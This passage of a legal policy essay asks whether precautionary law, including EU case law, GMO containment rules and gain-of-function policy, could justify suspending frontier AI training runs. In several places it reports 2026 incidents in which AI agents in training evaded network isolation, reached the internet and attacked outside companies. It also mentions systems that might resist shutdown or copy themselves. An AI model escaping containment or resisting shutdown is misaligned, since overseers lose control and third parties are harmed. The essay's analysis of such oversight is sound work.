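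Someone who feared an AI catastrophe would find it hard to show a personal stake, because the danger threatens everyone. The European Court of Human Rights faced the same difficulty over climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). It held that it could not simply apply its earlier pollution rulings to a global problem. It rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown sufficiently intense personal exposure, but it allowed their association to sue and found a violation. The court relied heavily on scientific findings about the climate, which have no equivalent for AI. On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho*, it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions.

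An association in a European country where a company trains frontier models would therefore have the best prospects, and people elsewhere would have much worse ones. The United States is not a party to the European Convention. It has ratified the covenant but has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints, and it denies that the covenant applies outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it offers tribunals that can hear such claims, but that advantage mostly disappears for the United States, where much of the training takes place.

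### From "development" to a training run

Druzin and colleagues write about the *development* of AI without separating training from deployment. In one passage, they agree that risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", but the reversed burden of proof they favour applies only when a product goes on the market, so a company could train a model and use it internally without meeting that burden. Their human rights argument applies earlier, because it covers the licensing and setting up of a dangerous activity and, they state, the design phase.

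The conclusion covers a training run only if someone also shows that the danger arises during training, or that waiting until deployment would be too late to prevent it. The escapes of 2026 support the first claim for reinforcement learning with tools. Theft of weights and risky internal use support the second for any frontier model. The article argues neither claim in detail, though it warns that an advanced system might resist being switched off or copy itself across the internet.

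A regulator would then have to decide which runs to cover, since most training produces systems no more dangerous than a spam filter. According to the article, new general-purpose models tend to display abilities their developers did not foresee. If so, a permit issued before a run would rest partly on guesswork, and tests during the run would be more informative. The barriers to building dangerous AI are also falling fast, by the article's account, so a rule that covered only the few largest developers might address less of the danger each year.

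With these additions, the argument supports a duty on states to find out which training runs are dangerous and to have a law that can deal with them, but not a duty to ban training. International courts give governments considerable freedom in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation to other researchers.

They also derive a duty to cooperate, because they think competition makes it nearly impossible for one country or company to slow down alone. They rely on the *MOX Plant* case, in which Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal in 2001 to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not stop the plant, but it ordered the two countries to consult and exchange information about the risks, because "prudence and caution" required it. A country worried about another's training runs could reasonably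 ask for the same kind of consultation and information.

### What international texts on AI provide

If states believed that precaution already governed AI, their agreements on AI would be an obvious place to say so. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its general principles include human dignity, transparency, accountability, reliability and safe innovation, but not precaution. Article 16 comes close, requiring each party to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on *uses* of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

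The convention largely excludes training, which is development rather than use. Under Article 3, most of the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Reinforcement learning in which the model can reach other people's computers might fall within that exception, but pretraining on an isolated cluster probably would not.

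UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is not binding, names the precautionary principle in its chapter on the environment. The principle applies there when there is no adequate evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards justify using it, so it again concerns applications. General Comment No. 36 goes further, but only for autonomous weapons. In it, the Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop and operate these weapons unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life, which resembles a reversed burden of proof.

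In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The panel's findings could matter to precautionary law even though they are not binding, because judges in the climate cases relied on the assessments of a similar body. If the AI panel found that loss of control was a plausible risk, an applicant could cite that finding as much stronger evidence than a survey.

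### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that it is paralysing because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Regulation also creates risks. If a government halts a training run, it gives up the medical benefits, and people may die for lack of them. A rule against taking uncertain risks with human life would therefore forbid both halting the run and allowing it.

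Critics of AI regulation raise further objections to delaying AI development. The law professor John McGinnis contrasts the certain benefits of AI with existential risks on which experts disagree, and would postpone regulating those risks until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, at a technology policy think tank, warned in 2019 that precaution would hold back growth, competitiveness and social progress. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) repeats concerns that precaution can distort priorities, protect domestic firms from competition and stifle innovation. The institute prefers to regulate large language models case by case, according to their application. A frontier model in training has no particular application yet, so this approach would barely regulate training.

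Druzin and colleagues first reply that precaution calls only for cost-effective measures. This limits waste but does not answer Sunstein's objection, because the cheapest way to prevent one catastrophe may still cause a different harm.

Their second, better reply comes from Sunstein himself. He accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these he favours a large margin of safety and demands less evidence that the harm is probable. This restriction removes most of the paralysis, because the ordinary costs of regulation no longer count as equally strong reasons for precaution against regulating. It also weakens McGinnis's case for waiting, because better knowledge is of little use if it arrives after an irreversible loss. AI fits the principle only if the feared catastrophe is plausible, so the argument still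 depends on the third premise.

Sunstein's narrower principle gives more support to notice, testing and security rules than to a long halt to training. Opponents of a halt can also point to possible disasters, such as a pandemic for which a better model would have found a treatment in time. Nobody can assign a reliable probability to that either, so the principle would again count both for and against a halt.

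## How EU courts carried precaution from the environment to health and safety

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions the precautionary principle only in Article 191, on environmental policy. EU judges nevertheless apply it to food, medicines and consumer safety. Their rulings bind the EU institutions and, within the scope of EU law, national governments, so Trouwborst's view that precaution applies only to the environment carries little weight inside the EU. A lawyer who wanted to restrict a training run there would have to meet the test the courts developed as they extended the principle.

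### British beef

In March 1996 scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE, or "mad cow disease", but thought exposure to it was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and other cattle products to any country.

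Britain replied that it had already taken adequate measures, and that the Commission could have chosen milder ones, such as an EU-wide ban on the tissues most likely to carry the infection. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the challenge and held that when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, EU institutions may act before the risk's "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent. On the same day it took the same view in *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, a case brought by British farmers and meat traders.

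The court drew support from the treaty's chapter on the environment, because one aim of environmental policy is to protect human health. It did not mention the precautionary principle by name, but later judges built on this link between environmental policy and health.

The court also looked at whether people were following the existing rules. Unannounced inspections, which began only in May 1995, had found that a significant proportion of slaughterhouses were not complying. Britain also had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be certain that a particular calf was free of the disease. Both facts helped justify a total ban. By analogy, an AI regulator could consider how a developer's safeguards work in practice. OpenAI's delay in stopping its September run is a similar failure.

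But the evidence in that case was much stronger than any evidence that training is harmful. People had already fallen ill, and the court called the link between the cattle disease and the human one probable. The judgment therefore leaves open how weak the evidence can be and still justify precaution.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to feed because it made animals grow faster. Denmark banned it in January 1998. Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and that doctors would then lose a related drug they needed for dangerous hospital infections. Nobody had proved that resistance spread this way had harmed a patient. The EU's scientific committee advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council, in which national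 ministers sit, banned it across the EU.

Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that the institutions could act without conclusive evidence and before the harm occurred. They could also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

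The court also held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a phrase that the case note *Precautionary principle* quotes from the judgment. Available scientific data must adequately support the claim of risk, even if they do not prove it. Nor may an authority aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, which is reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Scientists assess how likely and how serious the harm is, and the political authority decides how much risk the public should bear.

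The judges applied these requirements fairly leniently. In *Alpharma v Council* (2002), decided the same day, they upheld a ban on a second antibiotic, although the institutions had not obtained the scientific committee's opinion on that substance. They said this was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, where something else guaranteed scientific objectivity. The article *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* criticises both judgments as too lenient, because the court itself had called for as thorough a risk assessment as possible. An AI developer could not count on an EU court to examine a regulator's science closely.

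### Slimming drugs

In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw their authorisations for several appetite suppressants. When the EU's medicines committee reviewed the drugs in 1996, it knew that they could cause a rare and often fatal lung disease, and that patients lost only 2 to 5 kilograms on average and regained the weight after stopping treatment. It decided that the drugs could stay on the market with stronger warnings. Three years later it reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, because it believed that doctors now expected obesity treatments to work in the long term.

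The manufacturers challenged the withdrawal. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance reasoned that the treaty requires a high level of protection for health, consumers and the environment in all EU policies. It therefore called precaution "a general principle of Community law" that requires authorities to prevent specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put protection from those risks before economic interests.

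The companies still won, because the court held that these authorisations were a matter for the member states and the Commission had no power to order their withdrawal. It added that the decision would have been unlawful in any case, because a change in medical opinion without new data could not justify it.

The Commission appealed. In *Commission v Artegodan and Others* (2003), the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission lacked the power and did not examine the rest of the reasoning. It therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the broad definition, though it has since applied precaution to public health.

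Precaution governs how an authority uses the powers it has, but does not give it new ones. For AI, this limit matters more than the definition of precaution, because an official who wanted to stop a training run would first have to find a law that allowed it.

### The working test

The Commission had set out its own approach in a Communication of February 2000, and the court largely confirmed it in *Pfizer*. Under the Communication, an authority should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and states how uncertain it is. Any measure should then be:

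- proportionate to the level of protection the authority has chosen
- free of discrimination between comparable cases
- consistent with measures already taken in similar situations
- based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- open to review as scientists learn more

The EU's general food law of 2002 turned much of this into legislation. Article 7 lets authorities adopt provisional measures while they wait for better information, if an assessment has identified possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. They must restrict trade no more than necessary and review the measures within a reasonable time.

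Courts usually overturn a complex judgement of this kind only if it is manifestly wrong or the institution has clearly exceeded its discretion. In the beef case, the Court of Justice repeated the rule that an authority must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, but then asked only whether a worldwide export ban was manifestly inappropriate. It stressed that the situation was urgent and the ban was temporary.

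### What the institutions may do and what they must do

In both *United Kingdom v Commission* and *Pfizer*, the court allowed the EU institutions to act despite an objection. Article 7 of the food law also permits action, using the word "may". An EU institution that wanted to restrict dangerous training, and had the power to do so, could rely on both cases and on Article 7.

It is harder to show that EU law obliges anyone to act. *Artegodan* comes closest, because the court said that an authority must suspend or withdraw a medicine when new data raise serious doubts about it and when its benefits no longer outweigh its risks. But that duty applies within a licensing system, in which the authority has already assessed the product and has an explicit power to suspend it.

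In *Blaise* (2019), the Court of Justice considered what the legislature itself must do. The case began when activists who call themselves the Voluntary Reapers of GMOs damaged containers of the weedkiller Roundup in shops in south-western France, according to the court's press release, *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019). At their trial they argued that the EU's pesticide law breached the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supply the safety studies on their own products. The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

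The Court of Justice held that the EU legislature must comply with precaution when it makes rules on pesticides. Those rules must give the authorities enough information to judge the risks to health, and the court found that the pesticide law did so. The law could let manufacturers provide the studies because it also required them to prove that their products were safe and required the authorities to consider other reliable evidence. Röttger-Wirtz concludes in *Case C-616/17 Blaise and Others* that precaution plays only a limited part when the court reviews legislation.

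One could similarly argue that because the EU has chosen to regulate general-purpose AI models, its rules must let regulators find out whether a model endangers health, and that some of that information exists only during training. This argument would support a duty to report and test, but not a duty to stop training, because the court leaves the legislature a wide choice of means.

Few people could bring such a claim, because private citizens can rarely challenge EU legislation directly. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that families could not challenge the EU's climate targets as too weak, because the targets did not affect them individually in the way the treaty requires. The activists in *Blaise* got a ruling only because a prosecutor had charged them with a crime.

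### Whether software can endanger health

The *Artegodan* definition covers public health, safety and the environment, and has no equivalent of the International Law Commission's requirement of physical consequences. If an AI agent in training shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the harm would be to human life even though code caused it. An EU court would have little reason to treat those deaths differently from deaths caused by contaminated food. *Pfizer* also shows that the harm can be several steps removed from the activity. The antibiotic endangered people only if bacteria became resistant, the resistance spread to humans, and a doctor then needed the drug that no longer worked.

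EU legislation already treats software as a possible source of injury. A program that helps doctors make a diagnosis can be a medical device. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 requires authorities to take due account of the precautionary principle and to consider a product's ability to learn, among other features, when judging whether it is safe. This is probably the closest that binding EU law comes to applying precaution to AI by name. The regulation protects consumers from products on the market, so it does not cover a model that the developer has never offered to anyone.

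Stolen weights are a harder case, because the harm would come from someone's deliberate misuse. The EU's concern for safety may still extend to such misuse, since the EU restricts the sale of chemicals that terrorists could make into explosives, where the danger also lies in what a buyer might do. But if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, member states could object that the EU treaties make national security their own responsibility.

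The case for precaution is weaker for the economic harms people fear from AI, such as lost jobs and market concentration, because the principle does not cover these unless someone can connect them to health or safety.

No EU court appears to have decided a case about software, data or AI on precautionary grounds. Under the AI Act, developers have duties that begin during training, but the Act's articles do not invoke the precautionary principle.

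In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Its annex contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, which states that "robotics research activities should be conducted in accordance with the precautionary principle". Under the code, researchers should anticipate how their results might affect safety and take proportionate precautions, while encouraging progress that benefits society. The code therefore applies precaution to research itself, before there is a product to sell, as a case against training would also have to do.

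This is still weak authority, because the code is voluntary and a parliamentary resolution of this kind is not binding. The resolution also describes a smart robot as having at least minor physical support, which fits a delivery robot much better than a language model running on servers. A lawyer could cite the text to show that applying precaution to research is not new in the EU, but could not base a claim on it.

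### Suspending one training run

Suppose a company is training a frontier model in a French data centre. Training has reached the stage of reinforcement learning with tools, and the model's agents have twice got past the network restrictions and sent commands to outside computers. A regulator with the necessary legal power proposes to suspend the run for six weeks.

The regulator would need a risk assessment first. The Communication divides this work into four parts, which fit training reasonably well:

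- *Identifying the hazard.* What could agents at this stage of training do to an outside system? The regulator would need tests of a recent saved version of the model, since results for last year's model would say little about this one.
- *Describing the hazard.* How bad could the damage be, and could anyone reverse it? An agent that copies a file and one that can disable a hospital network call for different answers.
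- *Measuring exposure.* Which machines can the agents reach, what credentials might they find, and how quickly do staff stop a run after an alert?
- *Characterising the risk.* How likely is serious harm over the rest of the run, and how uncertain is that estimate?

Much of this information belongs to the developer. If the developer's records of what its agents did were incomplete, the regulator could cite the beef case, where the lack of reliable tracing counted in favour of the ban.

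The evidence on escape would satisfy the test in *Pfizer*. The logs from ROME and from OpenAI's runs record what agents did, and in the example the regulator also has observations from the run itself.

The evidence of a risk to human health is less complete. Nobody has reported that an escaped agent injured anyone, though the July break-ins showed that agents could attack real companies without being told to. The regulator would also need evidence that the model could disrupt a service on which lives depend, perhaps from a test against a copy of a hospital network. I think the risk would then meet the courts' standard, because the antibiotic ban also rested on evidence for each separate step, without proof that all the steps together had ever harmed a patient.

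A claim that this particular training run might lead to human extinction would probably fail, because neither the surveys of researchers nor Bostrom's argument shows that this model is capable enough to resist control. A court could reasonably treat the claim as hypothetical until tests revealed the relevant abilities.

The regulator would also struggle to justify suspending pretraining on an isolated cluster. The model has no tools at that stage, so the main danger to outsiders is theft of the weights. A suspension would leave the weights in place, and an order to secure them would address that danger more directly.

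Such alternatives also matter for proportionality in the first case. The company would argue that the regulator should have ordered it only to disconnect the agents from the network and let it carry on. This argument is strong if the disconnection works, but if agents have already got past two attempts at isolation, the regulator can answer that it has no reason to trust a third until someone has tested it. A court would probably uphold a six-week suspension that ends once the tests succeed, but probably not one with no end date and no conditions for resuming.

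Relying on Artegodan, the company might argue that growing alarm among researchers is only a change of opinion. That argument would rule out the surveys as evidence but not the logs, which are new data. The company would also have less protection than the drug manufacturers had, because no authority has assessed the training run. The manufacturers' products had passed an official assessment, and the court presumed that they were still acceptable until someone produced solid evidence against them.

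The cost to the company would count for fairly little, because the court in *Artegodan* put health before economic interests. Lost medical benefits would count for more, since they are health interests, and the court acknowledged the need not to reduce the range of treatments available to patients. A developer who could show that the delay would hold back a particular medical project would have a better argument than one who could show only that its chips would sit idle.

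The regulator would also have to treat comparable training runs alike. The Commission could single out Britain because 99.7% of confirmed BSE cases had occurred there. Published AI incidents are a less reliable guide to where the risk lies. A regulator that suspended only the company with the most published incidents might be punishing it for honesty, and other companies would learn to publish less.

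Timing would probably decide the matter in practice. Pfizer asked for the antibiotic ban to be lifted while its case was pending, and in June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health. The final judgment came more than three years later. A six-week suspension would end long before a court ruled on whether it was lawful.

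The developer also could not count on compensation if it eventually won. One of the slimming-drug manufacturers sued for its losses after the court had annulled the withdrawal. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in *Artegodan v Commission*.

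## Gene laboratories and ocean fertilisation: research that the law already restricts

An EU regulator would need statutory power to suspend a training run. The EU has had such a statute for genetic engineering since 1990, and it applies to work in closed laboratories even if no product follows. States have also agreed, less firmly, to restrict experiments that add iron to the sea. Both sets of rules were made while scientists disagreed about how dangerous the research was, so they are useful precedents for a precautionary law on training.

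### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually grew it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and colonise people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. No law required this, but researchers generally complied.

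About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to let most of the work resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive there. The participants therefore wanted to start with strict standards and relax them if later evidence allowed.

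They combined physical and biological barriers. The physical barriers included safety cabinets, air filters and laboratories kept at low pressure so that air flowed in, not out. The biological barriers were weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, and carriers of DNA that could grow only in particular hosts. Berg and colleagues expected the biological barriers to contribute most, but insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them. Some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and copying genes for toxins, had to wait because no existing barrier was good enough.

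The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared epidemics did not occur. Part of the reassurance came from an experiment in which NIH scientists, working under maximum containment, put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. A complete ban would have prevented that experiment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

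The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that people still dispute the broader meaning of the event. Most research continued under the scientists' precautions, so they were a fairly small burden, even if a sceptic can say that they were elaborate and the danger turned out to be small. Nobody could have known in 1975 that they were excessive. OpenAI followed a similar sequence in 2026 when it paused, rebuilt its defences and resumed, although its pause bound no other company.

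### Contained use and deliberate release

EU law on genetic engineering depends on whether a barrier separates the organism from the public. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which replaced a 1990 directive, covers the *contained use* of genetically modified micro-organisms. Contained use includes modifying, growing, transporting and destroying them behind specific containment measures. It also includes storing them, so the duties continue after the experiment ends.

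Before starting, the laboratory must assess the risk. It considers the original microbe, the inserted genes and where they came from, the resulting microbe, and the nature of the work. It then weighs how severe and how likely any harm would be, and assigns the work to one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | Examples of laboratory containment | What must happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
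| 1 | None or negligible | Protective clothing; easily cleaned benches | The laboratory notifies the authority once, when it first uses the premises |
| 2 | Low | Restricted access; a warning sign; measures to limit airborne droplets | It notifies each use. It may start at once if it has already notified the premises for class 2 or higher and met any consent requirements, and otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects |
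| 3 | Moderate | A separate laboratory that staff can seal and fumigate; usually low air pressure and filtered exhaust air | The authority must consent in writing. It has 45 days if it has already cleared the premises for such work, and otherwise 90 |
| 4 | High | All of this, plus an airlock, filters on incoming air, showers and a complete change of clothes | The same as for class 3 |

If there is doubt about the class, the laboratory must apply the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. The directive's recitals mention preventive action rather than precaution, but this rule is precautionary in effect because uncertainty leads to more protection. It also puts a modest burden of proof on a laboratory that wants a lower class.

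The authority can suspend or end work that has already begun if new information changes the assessment of its risks. The laboratory must report any accident immediately, and if a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must be in place before the work starts. Trade secrets receive some protection, but the laboratory cannot keep secret its name and location, the general characteristics of the organisms, the class of the work, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable effects.

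In practice, the burden is light for most laboratories. Most contained uses from 2009 to 2014 fell into the two lowest classes, according to a European Commission report summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

Stricter rules apply to *deliberate release*, the intentional introduction of a modified organism into the environment without specific containment. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs such releases and explicitly invokes the precautionary principle. The directive states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects "may be irreversible". The same reasoning would also apply to published model weights. A scientist who wants to plant a single field of modified maize for research needs written consent first. Member states must consult the public, and the authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent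 on that consultation or waiting for information.

Under the same directive's "step by step" principle, researchers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if their evaluation of earlier steps shows that the next one is acceptable. A product can reach the market only after satisfactory field tests. *Placing on the market* means making an organism available to others, even free of charge.

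### Training as contained use

Training a model, storing its weights and using it internally all resemble contained use, because the developer keeps the model behind barriers it has set up. Releasing the weights resembles deliberate release, even if they are free, because the rules for organisms also make no distinction between free and paid release. Deployment through a website falls between the two, because outsiders use the model but never have its weights.

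European gene laboratories have worked for more than three decades under rules that cover research while it is still inside the building. This answers an objection a developer might raise, that a dangerous thing cannot be regulated until it gets out. The comparison also gives a regulator a way to distinguish between training runs, with light duties for most and consent for a few.

The comparison with gene laboratories is weakest on how to assign a risk class before work begins. A safety officer can provisionally classify a modified flu virus based on the original virus, which doctors have studied for decades, although inserting a gene can produce surprises. The developer of a frontier model has no comparable basis for classifying it until they have tested it, during or after training.

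If a regulator applied the EU's rule on doubt literally, almost every frontier run would begin in the highest class. Developers could fairly complain that this treats ignorance as danger. It could also amount to a moratorium, as a demand for level 5 security would. The rule is easier to defend if the class can change during the run. A regulator could set a provisional class from tests of the developer's previous model, then revise it after testing saved versions of the new one, and again before reinforcement learning with tools. The directive already has a similar requirement for laboratories, which must reassess their work at once if the class is no longer correct or new knowledge casts doubt on the assessment.

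Containing an AI agent also differs from containing a microbe, which does not search for gaps in a filter. The agents in the 2026 incidents tried one route after another until they reached the internet. A fixed list of equipment, like the directive's, would therefore be a poor measure of safety for training with tools. A better test is the one Berg and colleagues required for weakened bacteria, under which a barrier counts only after someone has tried hard to break it.

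Weakened bacteria, which are less harmful if containment fails, have only a rough counterpart in AI. A developer could leave material about weapons out of the training data to make the model less harmful if it is stolen or escapes. But a capable model may infer some of the missing material or find it online, and the omission doesn't prevent the model from developing skills such as hacking from ordinary programming.

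### Experiments whose results are dangerous

Containment protects people from the organism but not from dangerous knowledge that the experiment produces. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its mind in 2012, after both teams revised their papers, and the journals published them that year. The Dutch government meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad.

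Such work is a form of *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted about three years, until December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

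A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

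The resulting policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could have significant negative consequences for society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes (United States Government, 2026). These include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Work that might produce such an outcome can still receive funding, but only if an independent body first reviews it and recommends that it go ahead. Agencies have 180 days to issue their own guidance, and the suspension continues until they have done so and set up the reviews.

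The policy has two features that suit training better than the EU's classes do. One is that it defines restricted work by its possible results. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, earlier policy relied mainly on a list of known dangerous agents, whereas the new one can cover any biological agent if the work could produce a listed result. A similar rule for AI could list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, without regulators having to know in advance which model would have them. The words "substantial risk" also extend the policy to research that might produce a listed result unintentionally, whereas the executive order's definition covered only research that seeks or achieves such a result.

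The other is the lead researcher's duty to halt a project immediately if it unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, and to inform the funding agency within 24 hours. A developer that found a dangerous ability in a saved version of a model would be in much the same position. Stopping the training would not be enough, though, because the weights would remain, just as a dangerous virus would remain in a laboratory's freezer after the experiment stopped.

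Researchers must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they judge their own proposals, so under the policy, knowledge can be part of the harm. This is a helpful precedent for model weights because it gives a reason to intervene before the dangerous information exists.

The precedent is much weaker than it first appears because the prohibition works through federal funding, and the United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation. Frontier developers pay for their own training runs, so a funding ban would barely affect them. However, the policy warns institutions outside the federal system that they may lose future federal contracts if their oversight is lax, and several AI developers sell to the government.

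The policy also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the organism in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will instead monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

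That exemption is a problem for anyone who cites gain-of-function rules as a precedent for restricting training. American officials considered AI when they wrote their strictest policy on biological research, and they restricted making a dangerous agent but not designing one. A supporter of restrictions can reply that a virus designed on a computer is harmless until someone builds it, while a trained model can attack a computer without a laboratory. That distinction is sound for hacking, but for biological weapons a model is much closer to the design than to the virus.

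Scientists also dispute whether the prohibition will make people safer. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts said the prohibition could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The policy tries to address this concern by permitting the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but researchers may not know at the start which experiments will lead to them.

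### Iron in the sea

In large parts of the ocean, microscopic plants have too little iron to grow well. Adding iron makes them multiply and absorb carbon dioxide. If they sink when they die, some of the carbon may stay in the deep sea for centuries. Scientists ran about a dozen small experiments from 1993, and by 2007 companies hoped to do the same on a large scale and sell carbon credits. Critics feared toxic blooms, water without oxygen and damage to food webs far from the site.

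In May 2008 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every state except the United States has joined, cited the precautionary approach and asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system of control. They made an exception for small-scale research in coastal waters, if scientists needed specific data, assessed the effects in advance and sold no carbon credits. Oceanographers objected that the coastal limit made little sense, because the important experiments take place in the open sea. In a wider decision on geoengineering in 2010, the members exempted small-scale research "in a controlled setting" rather than in coastal waters.

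Two older treaties, the London Convention of 1972 and its Protocol of 1996, regulate the dumping of waste at sea. A scientist who adds iron to the sea is not disposing of it, so it was unclear whether the treaties applied. In October 2008 their members resolved that legitimate scientific research counts as placing material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, which the treaties allow. They also resolved that, given the state of knowledge, any other fertilisation was contrary to the treaties' aims and governments should not permit it. The members brought a new technology under existing law by interpreting the treaties, without waiting to amend them.

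In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which research is legitimate. A government first checks whether the proposal is genuine science. The proposal must address a real research question, undergo peer review and bring no direct financial gain, and the researchers must commit to publishing their results. The government then examines the site, the likely exposure and effects, and the plans for managing risk. It should approve the experiment only if conditions keep the disturbance as small as practicable.

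None of these decisions is binding. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rule on ocean fertilisation binding on parties that accept it, and would let them add other kinds of marine geoengineering later. The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties to take effect. By 2025 it was not in force, because only a handful of the more than 50 parties had accepted it.

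### The voyage of LOHAFEX

An Indian and German expedition tested these rules before the assessment framework existed. The research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town in January 2009 for the South Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, where scientists planned to fertilise the core of a large, slowly rotating eddy. They called the experiment LOHAFEX, from *loha*, the Hindi word for iron.

Environmental groups protested that the site was far from any coast and so fell outside the exception agreed eight months earlier. Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The research ministry, which funded the German institute involved, told the scientists to add no iron until independent reviewers had examined the environmental and legal risks. The ship sailed on while the reviewers worked. On 26 January the research ministry allowed the experiment to go ahead because the reviews had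 found no reason to expect environmental damage.

The scientists spread several tonnes of dissolved iron over about 300 square kilometres and followed the patch for more than five weeks. The tiny plants multiplied at first, but small crustaceans ate many of them, and the water held too little silicon for the shelled algae that had bloomed in some earlier experiments. Very little additional carbon sank. This result was useful evidence against the companies' plans, and a ban without an exception for research would have prevented anyone from collecting it.

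The dispute also shows that a government can more easily delay a project it controls. Germany could impose a delay within days because the ministry paid for the work and a public institute ran the ship. In 2012 a company linked to an indigenous village released about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material off western Canada, partly in the hope of selling carbon credits, and the authorities began investigating only afterwards. Private AI developers are more like the Canadian company than the German institute in this respect.

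Ocean fertilisation has a serious flaw as a precedent for training because the experiment was itself a release. The scientists deliberately put iron into the open sea, where nothing contained it. Pretraining on an isolated cluster involves no such release. Ocean fertilisation is more comparable to releasing a model's weights, or to reinforcement learning in which the developer deliberately gives agents access to the live internet.

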